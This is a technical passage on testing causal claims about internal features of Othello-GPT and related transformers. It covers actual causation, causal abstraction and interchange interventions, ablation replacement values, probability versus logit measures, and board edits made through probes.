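When $W$ is empty, the second condition is the but-for test. Halpern's example of a forest fire has the same structure as the two-line move. Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. On the 2015 definition, the cause is the pair, lightning and match, and each is only "part of a cause". The original version and its first revision let the researcher set $W$ to values it did not actually have. If the match is set to absent, the lightning makes the difference, so the lightning counts as a cause by itself, and by the same reasoning so does the match. For C6, $c$ and $d$ are therefore two separate causes on the earlier definitions and two parts of one cause on the 2015 definition.

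The third condition distinguishes these cases from one in which $v$ is idle. In that case, removing $u$ and $v$ together also stops the network from choosing C6, but removing $u$ alone has the same effect, so $v$ is not part of the cause.

Whether $c$ is a cause or part of one also depends on which variables the model includes. Two small networks show how. Both compute $\max(c, d)$ correctly in every position. The first combines the lines symmetrically and the second uses the diagonal only as a backup:

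$$\begin{aligned}
\text{symmetric:}\quad z_{C6} &= 10\,(n_1 - n_2), & n_1 &= \max(0,\, c + d), & n_2 &= \max(0,\, c + d - 1);\\
\text{backup:}\quad z_{C6} &= 10\,(c + b), & b &= \max(0,\, d - c). & &
\end{aligned}$$

When both lines are present, $n_2$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.

| Intervention with both lines present | Logit of C6, symmetric | Logit of C6, backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Remove $c$ | 10 | 10 |
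| Remove $d$ | 10 | 10 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Remove $c$, hold $n_2$ or $b$ at its actual value | 0 | 0 |
| Remove $d$, hold $n_2$ or $b$ at its actual value | 0 | 10 |

Ordinary removal experiments (the first four rows) cannot distinguish the networks. The last two rows use $n_2$ or $b$ as the set $W$, and each line feature in the symmetric network now passes Halpern's test by itself. Halpern gets the same result for the forest fire by adding variables for whether the match, the lightning or both started it. He considers this a merit of the definition, since someone who puts the mechanism into the model presumably cares about it.

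In the backup network only $c$ is a cause, and $d$ is not even part of one. Philosophers call this preemption. In Halpern's main example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without her throw, so her throw fails the but-for test. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit, the bottle survives without her throw. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes the general pattern as two routes, each possibly sufficient, of which only one is actually used.

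A weakness of these verdicts is that the fifth row describes the symmetric network in a state it never enters in an ordinary run, with $n_2 = 1$ and only one line on the board. The definition is also disputed. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account and proposes a definition based on the idea that a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that suffices for the outcome. By that idea, $c$ is a cause in its own right, since the column alone suffices for C6. Halpern himself knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is right and thinks the best one can do is show that it is useful.

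Whichever definition we choose, a feature whose removal changes nothing may be idle, or another feature may be enough to support the move without it. For the two-line move, we can tell these cases apart by removing $d$ first and then $c$. In both networks, the logit of C6 falls from 10 to 0 at the second step, whereas removing an idle copy such as $v$ would never change it.

### How much detail belongs in the cause?

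In the example position, at least three things could be called the cause of the 20% on C6: the whole vector of 512 numbers in the residual stream, the pattern of discs in the column, or the feature "C6 is legal". Intervening on any of them can change the outcome. The philosopher Stephen Yablo's principle of proportionality (1992) helps choose among them. Geiger and colleagues retell his example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson target, naming crimson as the cause would be misleading, because the bird would also have pecked at a scarlet one.

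The full vector is too detailed a cause by this standard, since many slightly different vectors would lead to the same probabilities. The column pattern is also too detailed, because C6 would keep its 20% without it. The legality feature has the right level of detail if the effect is "C6 gets 20% rather than almost nothing". The answer can change for a different effect. If the network later has to compute who owns C5 after Black plays C6, the column pattern is the proportional cause, since the diagonal flips D5 but not C5.

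Woodward's later writing adds specificity, in two senses. In the first, a cause is specific if it affects few things. The legality feature for C6 changes one logit, whereas wiping out the whole stream changes all 60, so a fall in C6's probability after a wipe-out is not evidence that the stream has any particular connection to C6. This comparison should use logits, because removing one legality feature also raises the probabilities of the other legal moves. In the second sense, a cause is specific if many different values of it lead to many different values of the effect, as with a radio's tuning dial but not its on/off switch. The full vector is more specific in this sense, because it can produce any distribution over moves, while the legality feature can only switch C6 on or off.

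The column feature affects the choice of C6 only in positions where no other line makes the move legal, while the legality feature affects it in all positions. This broader effect is a reason to prefer the legality feature in general statements about the network, provided that the network has such a feature. If the neurons for each line write directly to the C6 logit, then "C6 is legal" is a label for several neurons, and there is no single variable for it that anyone can set.

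### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues give a precise meaning to such labels. They treat the network as one causal model and a short algorithm that people can read as another, and they ask when the second is a faithful simplification of the first. An alignment assigns to each variable of the algorithm a group of variables in the network, along with a rule for translating the group's values. Groups do not overlap, and the alignment can leave parts of the network out. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening and translating can be done in either order: changing the network and then translating its state gives the same result as translating the change and making it in the algorithm. Writing $\mathcal{L}$ for the network, $\mathcal{H}$ for the algorithm, $\tau$ for the translation of states and $\omega$ for the translation of interventions, this is

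$$\tau(\text{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that has a counterpart in the algorithm, where $\text{Solve}$ gives the values that all variables end up with.

The usual way to test this is the interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on a base input, but gives one group of variables the values it has on a source input. The same swap in the algorithm yields a prediction. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of swaps for which the two outputs agree:

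$$\text{IIA} = \Pr_{(\text{base},\,\text{source})}\big[\text{output of network after swap} = \text{output of algorithm after swap}\big].$$

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% means that the algorithm exactly abstracts the network. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats a lower score as approximate abstraction, with the score giving the degree. IIA equals ordinary accuracy if every base is its own source, but it is more demanding with different sources. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that is correct on all four possible inputs, each a pair of truth values. Swapping either of two variables for each of the 16 ordered pairs of inputs gives 32 interventions. The network and the algorithm disagree on 6 of them, so the IIA is 81.25%.

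For C6, the algorithm could have variables for the column, the diagonal and legality. With C4, C5 as the base and C4, C3 as the source, swapping the legality feature should remove C6 from the network's moves and leave the other four. The algorithm predicts that swapping only the column feature will change nothing, because the diagonal still makes C6 legal, so overdetermination does not undermine the test.

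However, it does make a high score easy to get. Suppose the researcher has mistakenly aligned the column variable with a copy of it that the network never uses. Swapping the copy never changes the output, and the algorithm predicts a change only if the base has no diagonal and the source differs from it in the column. If the four combinations of column and diagonal are equally common, the algorithm predicts a change in a quarter of swaps, so the unused copy gets an IIA of 75%. If each line occurs independently in 10% of positions, the IIA is about 84%, and if every base position has the diagonal, it is 100%. An IIA is therefore hard to interpret without the score of a feature known to be unused and a mixture of positions in which the variable should matter.

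Because features are often directions rather than single neurons, the swap usually needs a change of coordinates first. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a model that stores two binary inputs in two neurons after a 20° rotation. Each neuron holds a mixture of both inputs, so setting one neuron alters the stored values of both. Undoing the rotation gives one coordinate per input, and the researcher can then swap one coordinate and reapply the rotation. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) notes that a method for finding such alignments has made interchange interventions practical in large language models.

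### Carrying information and using it

Philosophers have asked a related question about what it takes to represent something, since tree rings carry information about a tree's age but are not usually said to represent it. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske argues, roughly, that an internal state represents a condition when the system has recruited it to control behaviour because it indicates that condition. Jacqueline Harding (2023) adapted this line of thought to language models with three requirements: the activations carry information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. The stricter standard that Beckmann and Queloz take from Yetman and Williams similarly requires that the feature play a causal role and that the system exploit it in a way that explains the system's success.

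The copy $v$ carries perfect information about whether C6 is legal but fails the second requirement. The copy $u$ and the column feature $c$ both meet it. Removing $c$ in the example position changes nothing, but use depends on how the network works in general. In a position where only the column makes C6 legal, $c$ determines whether the network can play there.

A feature can affect the move choice without helping to explain why the network plays legally. If some component lowered the logit of C6 by 1 whenever $v$ was 1, the probability of C6 in the example position would be 8.4% instead of 20%, and removing $v$ would change the move choice. The feature would track legality and affect the move, but it would make the network worse at its task. An ablation would count $v$ as a success if it recorded only whether the output changed, but not if it also compared the changed output with the rules.

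A researcher can easily make the invented network misrepresent the board. Setting $u$ to 1 on the record C4, C3 makes it treat the illegal C6 as a fifth legal move and give it a 20% probability. The real Othello-GPT also chooses an illegal top move in a few positions without any intervention. If the legality feature for that move were high in those positions, the network would be misrepresenting the board and acting on the error. If the feature were low, something else must have produced the illegal move, and there would be less reason to think the feature controls the choice.

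Dretske's "because" is harder to test. Interventions on the finished network can show that it uses $u$, but not that it came to use $u$ because $u$ tracks legality. Beckmann and Queloz cite an argument by Mollo and Millière that training is a form of selection and can give internal states such functions. The argument looks plausible for Othello-GPT, because the training penalty falls when the network raises the C6 logit only where C6 is legal. Direct evidence would have to come from the training run, for instance by measuring how much the positions where C6 was legal strengthened the connection from $u$ to that logit.

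## What happens to the choice when the feature is removed?

The most direct way to find out whether a network needs a feature for a move is to take the feature away. An ablation has four steps:

1. Choose the feature, which may be one neuron, a group of neurons, an SAE unit or a direction in the residual stream.
2. Choose a value to put in its place.
3. Run the network on a record of moves, overwrite the feature when the computation reaches it, and let the rest proceed.
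4. Compare the new distribution over moves with the original one.

The choice of replacement value and the choice of measure can each change the apparent size of the effect several times over.

Step 3 also has two versions, which He, Ge and colleagues (2024) name in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In causal ablation, all later components recompute their outputs, while in direct ablation only the component under study does. For a legality feature, causal ablation gives the total effect on the logit of C6, and direct ablation at the final linear map gives the direct effect.

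### Choosing the replacement value

The invented network from the earlier sections shows what the options do. Its feature $u$ is 1 when C6 is legal and 0 otherwise, and the logit of C6 is 10 times the feature. Suppose that the same four other moves are legal in every position, with logits of 10, that illegal moves have logits of 0, and that C6 is legal in one position out of five. Researchers commonly use four kinds of replacement:

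- Zero ablation sets the feature to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set of inputs, here 0.2, which gives C6 a logit of 2.
- Resample ablation gives it the value it has on another input, drawn at random.
- Optimal ablation sets it to the constant that keeps the network's output closest to the original on average. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed this method.

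The last column of the table measures the effect of ablation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_m p_m \log(p_m/q_m)$, where $p$ is the original distribution over moves and $q$ is the distribution afterward. It is 0 when the two are identical.

| Replacement | Probability of C6 when legal | Probability of C6 when illegal | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.001% | 0 |
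| Zero | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.36 |
| Mean | 0.008% | 0.008% | 0.28 |
| Resample | 20% in one run of five, otherwise 0.001% | 20% in one run of five, otherwise 0.001% | 0.32 |
| Optimal | 4% | 4% | 0.07 |

The optimal constant is about 0.82. It gives C6 a probability of 4% in every position, which is the average of its original probabilities (20% in one position out of five). No network could do better without information about whether C6 is legal.

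All four methods remove the same information, but zero ablation does five times as much damage as the optimal constant because in this network 0 means that C6 is illegal. According to Li and Janson, a replacement can do damage by deleting information about the input and also by "spoofing" the later layers with false information. The false information may make the network treat one input as another, or it may conflict with the output of other components and produce a state that never arose in training.

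Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input does less damage than the optimal constant. The expected damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage done by each constant, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest member. The optimal constant has no formula, so researchers search for it numerically. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the search starts from the mean and runs for at most 1,000 steps of gradient descent.

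Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on sentences where the model must work out which of two people receives something. For the median component, replacing its output with the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the importance that the older methods attributed to a typical component therefore came from spoofing.

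Using the optimal constant shows how much the network relies on information about C6, but it doesn't suit every question. Testing whether the network would still play C6 if it represented the move as illegal requires the value that stands for "illegal", which is 0 in the invented network. In a real network, nobody knows that value in advance. For this reason, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value and repeats its zero-ablation experiments with means in place of zeros to check that the findings hold.

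*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference set. If a researcher averages the legality feature over positions in which C6 is always legal, the mean is 1, and the ablation changes nothing. Mean ablation averages the activation, while resample ablation, in the words of *The Hydra Effect*, averages the effects of different ablations. The mean row of the table therefore has one low probability, and the resample row has a mixture of 20% and almost 0%.

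The choice between zero ablation and mean ablation matters less for sparse features. He et al. note that dictionary features are inactive on most inputs, so their means are close to zero and the two ablations usually give about the same result. The same should hold for a neuron that fires only when a particular line is on the board.

### Removing a whole direction

A researcher can overwrite a neuron's value directly, but a direction in the residual stream needs a small calculation first. If a probe has learned the direction $w$, and $h$ is the stream, the researcher subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along $w$:

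$$\tilde h = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

After the removal, $w \cdot \tilde h = 0$ on every input, so the probe gives the same answer for every position. The later layers run on $\tilde h$. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) developed the method into a test of whether a network uses a property.

One projection may leave traces of the property elsewhere, so Elazar and colleagues repeat the projection. They train a new probe on what remains, project out its direction too, and stop when no probe does noticeably better than always giving the most common answer. The invented network also stores an idle copy $v$ of the legality of C6, so projecting out $v$ would leave $u$ for the next probe to find.

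One test of the method used BERT, a language model that predicted words with about 94% accuracy when the words were visible in the input. Probes could recover from its final vectors both a word's coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) and whether the word began a phrase. Removing the part of speech took 264 directions and lowered the accuracy to 61.9%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%, so most of the loss came from the information in the directions removed. Removing the phrase boundaries left the accuracy at 94.2%, although a probe had detected them with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the same answer. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from removal. That is a small sample, but the phrase boundary result alone shows that a network can carry a property up to its last layer without using it there.

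Repeated projection can also remove far too much. To erase grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the work and found that for two of three properties, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones. They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per class, the difference between the average vector of that class and the average of all the others. For fine-grained parts of speech, this meant removing 45 directions instead of 765. Accuracy fell to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% after removing 45 random directions. With this method, a yes-or-no property such as the legality of C6 requires removing only one direction.

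Singh and colleagues applied projection to Othello-GPT to test whether the network stores the board more than once. For each square, they trained a probe on the residual stream after layer 5, then removed the two directions that separate the probe's three answers. Accuracy was 99.4% before the removal, but a new probe trained afterward scored 33%, no better than chance. The 33% figure presumably weights the three answers equally, since always answering "empty" would do better over a whole game. They conclude that the representation is unique.

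The conclusion is too strong for exact copies. A probe on the invented network would learn the direction halfway between $u$ and $v$. The sum of the two copies, $\ell u + \ell v$, lies exactly along that direction, so one projection removes both, and a retrained probe can't recover $\ell$. The logit of C6 also falls to 0. The experiment would correctly show that the network uses something along the probe's direction, but it would also make the idle copy appear partly responsible.

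### How a change in a logit becomes a change in probability

After the ablation, the researcher has to choose a measure. The obvious one is the fall in the move's probability, but softmax makes it hard to interpret. If a move has probability $q$ and an ablation lowers its logit by $\delta$ while leaving the other logits alone, its new probability is

$$q' = \frac{q\,e^{-\delta}}{1 - q + q\,e^{-\delta}}.$$

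The result depends on how many other moves are competing. The table below shows the effect of an ablation that lowers one move's logit by 2 when $K$ legal moves are initially equally likely.

| Legal moves | Before | After | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 11.9% | 38.1 |
| 5 | 20% | 3.3% | 16.7 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.5% | 8.5 |

The feature has the same effect on the logit in each row, but the probability falls more than four times as much with two legal moves as with ten. The measure fails when there is only one legal move. If the other 59 logits are lower by 10, the probability falls only from 99.7% to 98.1%, because no other logit is close enough for its move to gain much probability. A feature with the same effect throughout the game would therefore appear to gain and lose importance as the number of legal moves changed.

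The fall in probability also saturates. With ten equally likely legal moves, lowering one move's logit by 2 cuts its probability from 10% to 1.5%, and lowering it by 4 cuts it to 0.2%. Doubling the effect on the logit increases the fall only from 8.5 points to 9.8, so averaging probability falls makes weak and strong ablations look more alike than they are.

For reasons like these, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend measuring the difference between two candidate answers' logits. They also found that measuring probability can miss components that work against the right answer. In Othello, the second candidate can be an illegal move or another legal one, and the earlier comparisons of C6 with A1 and with B6 show how much the result depends on which is used.

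Counting errors is even less sensitive. Singh and colleagues call an output accurate if the $K$ highest-ranked squares are the $K$ legal ones. In one of their examples of what this measure misses, an ablation lowered the logit of D1 from 8.56 to 4.05, while the illegal squares stood at about 2.19. The output still counted as accurate because D1 ranked above every illegal square. However, if there were eight legal moves with similar logits before the ablation, the probability of D1 fell from about 12% to less than 0.2%.

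### Neurons that detect a line

A 2024 project that Singh and colleagues later extended ran the first large set of ablations on move-predicting neurons in Othello-GPT. It started by breaking the rules into line patterns, each of which is one way of making a move legal, such as "C6 is empty, C5 holds an opposing disc and C4 holds the player's own". The board has 1,036 such patterns, 15 to 18 for each square.

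The researchers treated each MLP neuron as a detector that reports a pattern when its activation exceeds a threshold. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision (how often a pattern is present when the neuron fires) and recall (how often the neuron fires when a pattern is present):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Most of these neurons respond to several patterns, so the researchers compared each neuron with a union of patterns that all make the same square legal. Across 60,000 board positions, 610 neurons matched such a union with an F1 above 0.99. At that threshold, the neurons in layers 4 to 6 alone covered 75.2% of all patterns. At an F1 above 0.9, they covered 90.6%.

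These neurons predict legality almost perfectly whenever one of their patterns is present. The researchers ablated them in positions that contained one of those patterns. In layers 3 to 6, the probability of the square that the pattern makes legal fell by 1.5% on average, and the probability of each other square rose by 0.03%. These must be percentage points, since 1.5 points shared among 59 other squares is about 0.03 each. The effect is in the expected direction but small. For a move that starts at 10%, it is equivalent to lowering the logit by about 0.18.

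In layer 7, the last layer, removing the neuron raised the probability of the legal square by 15 points. These neurons fire when the move is legal, but the vector they add to the residual stream lowers that move's logit. Labelling them "legal-move features" because of their F1 scores would correctly describe when they fire but not how they affect the move.

A neuron that works against legal moves can improve the network's predictions, because the ideal output gives every legal move the same probability. If earlier layers have pushed one legal move too high, a neuron that pushes it back down corrects the error. The researchers suggest this explanation but did not test it. The arithmetic is compatible with it. If one of ten legal moves rose from 10% to 25% at the expense of the other nine, the average training penalty would rise from 2.303 to 2.375, even though the network's top move would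 still be legal.

Not all last-layer features suppress moves. He and colleagues trained a smaller Othello network with 6 layers and a 128-dimensional residual stream. In the output of its last MLP, they found dictionary features that mark a particular square as legal and add to that square's logit. They calculated these contributions without ablating the features, so the evidence covers only the direct path to the logits.

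### Trees, replacements and a control

Singh and colleagues wanted a description of each neuron that a program could find and test automatically, so they fitted a decision tree to every MLP neuron, using 6,000 games. Each tree predicted its neuron's activation from the answers to up to four successive yes-or-no questions. The questions were about whether a square was "mine", "yours" or empty, which move came last and which discs it flipped.

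The measure of fit is $R^2$, the proportion of the variation in a neuron's activation that the tree reproduces. In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons had an $R^2$ above 0.7. Simpler methods, such as a weighted sum of a few board facts, fitted less well. The rules of the game would lead us to expect this, since a line exists only if several squares are in the right state together. Each path through a tree to a high activation is a list of conditions joined by "and", and the neuron's full description joins these paths by "or".

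A good fit shows only that a tree can describe how the neuron varies with the board. To test whether the network uses what the trees describe, Singh and colleagues replaced the activations of the well-fitted neurons with the trees' outputs, across groups of layers at once. They left out layer 7, which simple rules do not describe well. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, and its output distribution stayed close to the original. When they instead set the same neurons to zero or to their means, accuracy dropped sharply, most of all in layers 5 and 6.

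The network would have worked just as well with trees in place of these neurons if it had never used the neurons. Ablation rules that out, but it doesn't show which part of the neurons' activity matters. Together, the two results support the claim that the network depends on these neurons and that the trees capture most of what it uses from them.

The more specific experiment tests whether a neuron matters for the line identified by its tree. For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns of three squares that make it legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column, both equally far from the centre of the board. They randomly assigned one as the test pattern and the other as the control. Using positions from 500 games, they set the neurons whose trees respond to the test pattern to zero, both in positions with the test pattern but not the control and in positions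 with the control but not the test pattern.

The square is legal in both kinds of position, so the ablation should impair the network equally in both if the neurons detect legality in general, and mainly where the test line is present if they detect that line. The results were weaker for the 12 squares that surround the four central ones, and Singh and colleagues suggest that the computation for those squares is spread across more neurons. They therefore also report averages over the other 48 squares.

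| Measure | Test line present | Control line present | Ratio, 48 squares | Ratio, all 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in logit | 1.854 | 0.682 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Average fall in top-$K$ accuracy | 0.0016 | 0.00065 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% | 6.0 | 3.1 |
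| Below 1% | 7.7% | 0.76% | 10.1 | 3.9 |

The same ablations have about twice the effect of the control by one measure and ten times the effect by another. Saturation accounts for much of the gap. With ten equally likely legal moves, a fall of 0.682 in a move's logit cuts its probability by 47%, and a fall of 1.854 cuts it by 83%, so the ratio of the losses is only 1.8. The threshold measures count only large effects, which the control neurons rarely produce. Singh and colleagues' headline 5- to 10-fold effect comes from applying the stricter thresholds to 48 squares, which they selected after seeing where the results were weak. On all 60 squares, the threshold measures give ratios between 3 and 4.

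The averages also obscure how much the effect varies between positions. Removing the neurons for a line nearly eliminates the move in some positions and only weakens it in others. With ten legal moves, a move's logit has to fall by at least 2.4 for its probability to drop below 10% of the original, and by 4.7 for it to drop below 1%. If every ablation had lowered the logit by the average of 1.854, no position would have met even the loosest threshold, but about a third did. In the other two thirds, the average fall can have been no more than about 1.1.

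### Why the move usually survives

The choice of positions is part of the explanation. Singh and colleagues excluded those that contained both the test and the control pattern, but their stated selection rule does not cover the other 13 to 16 patterns for the same square. Where one of these was also present, it made the move legal on its own, so the network could correctly keep playing the move after the ablation. If an ablation did not change the move in such a position, the neurons could still be doing exactly what their trees describe.

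The selection of neurons is also incomplete, because about half of the neurons in layer 5 do not fit a small tree well. A tree with four questions in a row cannot describe a line of three opposing discs, which involves five squares, so a neuron that detects both short and long lines may fit badly and be missed. Singh and colleagues take the incomplete effect as a sign that the network has other mechanisms for predicting moves. Later layers may also compensate for what the ablation removes, a problem called self-repair, which is discussed in a later section.

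The fall in the control positions has a simpler explanation. Many neurons detect any of several lines for one square, so some of the neurons collected for a diagonal probably fire for the column too. Removing them should hurt the move in both kinds of position, which lowers the ratio without making the neurons any less causal.

Ablation can have a much more complete effect when a network has a separate neuron for each decision. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an 8-layer network on step-by-step Sudoku solutions. They found 91 neurons in the last MLP that each fire when a particular cell is a "naked single", meaning it has only one possible digit left. Of the 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron and 10 have two.

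Researchers took 1,000 boards with two naked singles and fixed the neurons for the cell the network was about to fill at their mean values. The logit of the correct placement in that cell fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit of the placement in the other cell rose by 0.66. The network had divided its probability roughly evenly between the two cells, so the intervention removed nearly all the probability of the correct placement in the target cell. The other cell is a control on the same board and in the same run, so differences between positions cannot explain the result.

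When one of the neurons fires, it raises the logits of all nine digits for its cell by about the same amount. The layers before it have already ranked the correct digit first in 98.8% of cases. The neuron therefore explains only why the network fills that cell now instead of another, and earlier features explain which digit it writes there.

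## What happens to the choice when the feature is given a different value?

An ablation tests only whether the network gets worse without a feature, and many kinds of damage can make a move less likely. Giving the feature a value that represents a different board tests a more detailed prediction, because the rules of Othello determine which moves the network should stop predicting and which it should start predicting. Accidental damage is unlikely to produce the right new moves.

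In the earlier position after C4 and C5, Black can play B6, C6, D6, E6 or F6. If a researcher changes D5 from White to Black inside the network and leaves the record of moves alone, D6 becomes illegal on the edited board because its column no longer contains a white disc to bracket. B5 and F5 become legal because each now brackets a white disc against D5. The other four moves stay legal. A network that computes its moves from the board features should therefore drop D6 and add B5 and F5, so a network that ignores the edit will be wrong about those three squares.

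No game can reach the edited board, because it has four black discs and two white ones, and any two opening moves leave each player with three. If the network still gives the right moves, it can't be recalling them from training.

### Editing the board through a probe

Li and colleagues made edits of this kind with their two-layer probes. Training a probe changes the probe's weights to fit the activations. To edit, they kept the weights fixed and changed the activation until the probe reported the board they wanted:

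1. Choose a square and a new state for it, which defines a target board $B'$.
2. Feed the residual stream $x$ at the latest move into the probe, and compute the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which measures how far the probe's answer is from $B'$.
3. Shift $x$ in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and repeat for several steps. With $\alpha$ for the step size, each step is

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

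4. Let the next layer run on the edited stream, then edit its result in the same way, and continue to the last layer.

The fourth step is necessary because the edit changes the stream only at the latest move. Attention heads in later layers still read the unedited streams at earlier moves, and what they add can undo the change. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped C4 after the fifth layer, and the probe for the sixth layer gave the old colour again. The flip lasted after they repeated the edit in a few layers.

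The test covered 1,000 positions from legal play and 1,000 that no game can reach. Each trial changed one disc and compared the network's $N$ highest-ranked moves with the $N$ legal moves on the edited board, counting false positives and false negatives as errors. Editing the last five layers worked best, with an average of 0.12 errors on the reachable boards and 0.06 on the unreachable ones. Without an edit, the network averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors against the same target boards.

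Both lists have $N$ members, so every wrong move in the network's list leaves a legal one out, and errors come in pairs. With an average of 0.12 errors, the network therefore got every move right in at least 94% of cases. For the unreachable boards, it did so in at least 97%.

Although the edits continue up to the last layer, the network still has to work out the new moves from the rest of the board. The loss depends only on the colours of squares, not on moves. The same change to D5 should add B5 and F5 in the example position but quite different moves in another.

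Li and colleagues also mapped which squares matter for a move by editing one square at a time and recording how far the move's probability fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with large drops were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares also had large drops, as expected from its training on experts' games. Such a map can miss squares that matter when several lines make a move legal. In the example position, no single flip makes C6 illegal, so the map for C6 would be nearly blank even if the network computes its legality from the discs on those lines.

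### Editing by adding a vector

Once Nanda and colleagues had linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty", they could replace the gradient steps with one addition per layer. To make D5 "mine", they added the probe's direction for that answer, scaled by a constant:

$$x' \leftarrow x + \alpha\, w_{\text{D5, mine}}.$$

They used 1,000 test cases and counted errors the same way as Li and colleagues. They also erased discs, which Li and colleagues had not tried.

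| Edit | Average errors after edit | Average errors without edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, gradient steps | 0.12 | 2.723 |
| Flip a disc, added vector | 0.10 | 2.723 |
| Erase a disc, gradient steps | 0.11 | 2.73 |
| Erase a disc, added vector | 0.02 | 2.73 |
| Flip a disc after move 30, added vector | 0.112 | 1.988 |
| Subtract "just flipped" | 0.486 | 1.686 |

Adding the vector works at least as well as the gradient steps. It also gives better evidence about a particular feature, because the vector for "D5 is mine" is the same in every position, apart from its scale, while a gradient step can change the stream differently in each position.

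The last row tests a different feature, using directions Nanda and colleagues found that indicate whether the latest move flipped a given disc. In the example position, White's C5 flipped D5 from Black to White, so subtracting "D5 was just flipped" should give the same board as adding "D5 is mine", with D5 black again. The edit removed about 71% of the errors, which shows that the direction affects the moves. Its role is uncertain because a disc that the opponent has just flipped is always "yours", so the direction may work partly by overlapping with the "yours" direction.

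The error count, like the top-$K$ accuracy used for ablations, does not measure how much probability each move gets. Baldwin's *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* reports that the new legal moves in Nanda's first experiments were much less probable than the old ones. Baldwin trained a similar network on 5 million random games and flipped two discs at once by adding vectors after layer 4 only. The moves that had become illegal disappeared, and the new legal moves got the same probability as the other legal moves.

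In another of Baldwin's edits, flipping A1 from White to Black should have left the legal moves unchanged, but the network nearly stopped playing B4, which was still legal. The probe's directions for A1 and B2 are not perpendicular, so the vector for A1 had also flipped B2. The output was wrong for the intended board but consistent with the board the probe decoded after the edit. An edit meant to change one feature can therefore change several, and a changed move is then evidence only about their combined effect.

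Accurate probes do not guarantee successful edits. Baldwin trained another network on games in which each player favoured one corner of the board. A probe identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy, but the same kind of probe reached 93% on a network that had not been trained on such games, because the positions of the discs reveal the corner. Adding the vector for a new corner changed the top move, but the network still ranked the old corner's move above the other legal ones. A larger vector made all moves about equally likely, legal or not.

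### Which layers respond to an edit

The repeated edits show that the board features matter somewhere between the first edited layer and the last. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* edits one layer at a time to find out where. The paper takes a position with two possible next moves, A and B, and runs the network on the game record ending with move B. At a single layer, it replaces the activation with one that its linear probe decodes as the board after move A. If the network uses the board at that layer, its logits should now resemble those it gives after move A.

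Averaged over 50 games, the edit worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no effect in the last two layers, although probes are about as accurate there as in any other layer. The board features there seem to fit the causal graph in which no later computation uses the feature. The researchers suggest that the network has worked out the board state by the middle layers and computes its moves from it there.

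Only the final linear map follows the last layer, which explains the result there. A linear map can't require both an opposing disc on one square and a disc of one's own on another, so changing a board feature at that layer could only shift each logit by a fixed amount, regardless of the other discs. The same limit may explain why editing the board had no effect in the one-layer network, even though that network chose a legal move about 95% of the time and a probe found the board in it. A network with four layers and one attention head per layer behaved much like the full-size one.

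The failure late in the game is harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that the network may rely on surface statistics once few moves remain. Nanda and colleagues, however, edited positions after move 30 at every layer and cut the errors from 1.988 to 0.112. They also found that an edit must cover enough layers to change the predictions. Information from earlier layers may survive an edit at a single layer, or later layers may undo it, so a failed edit at one layer doesn't show that the network ignores the board.

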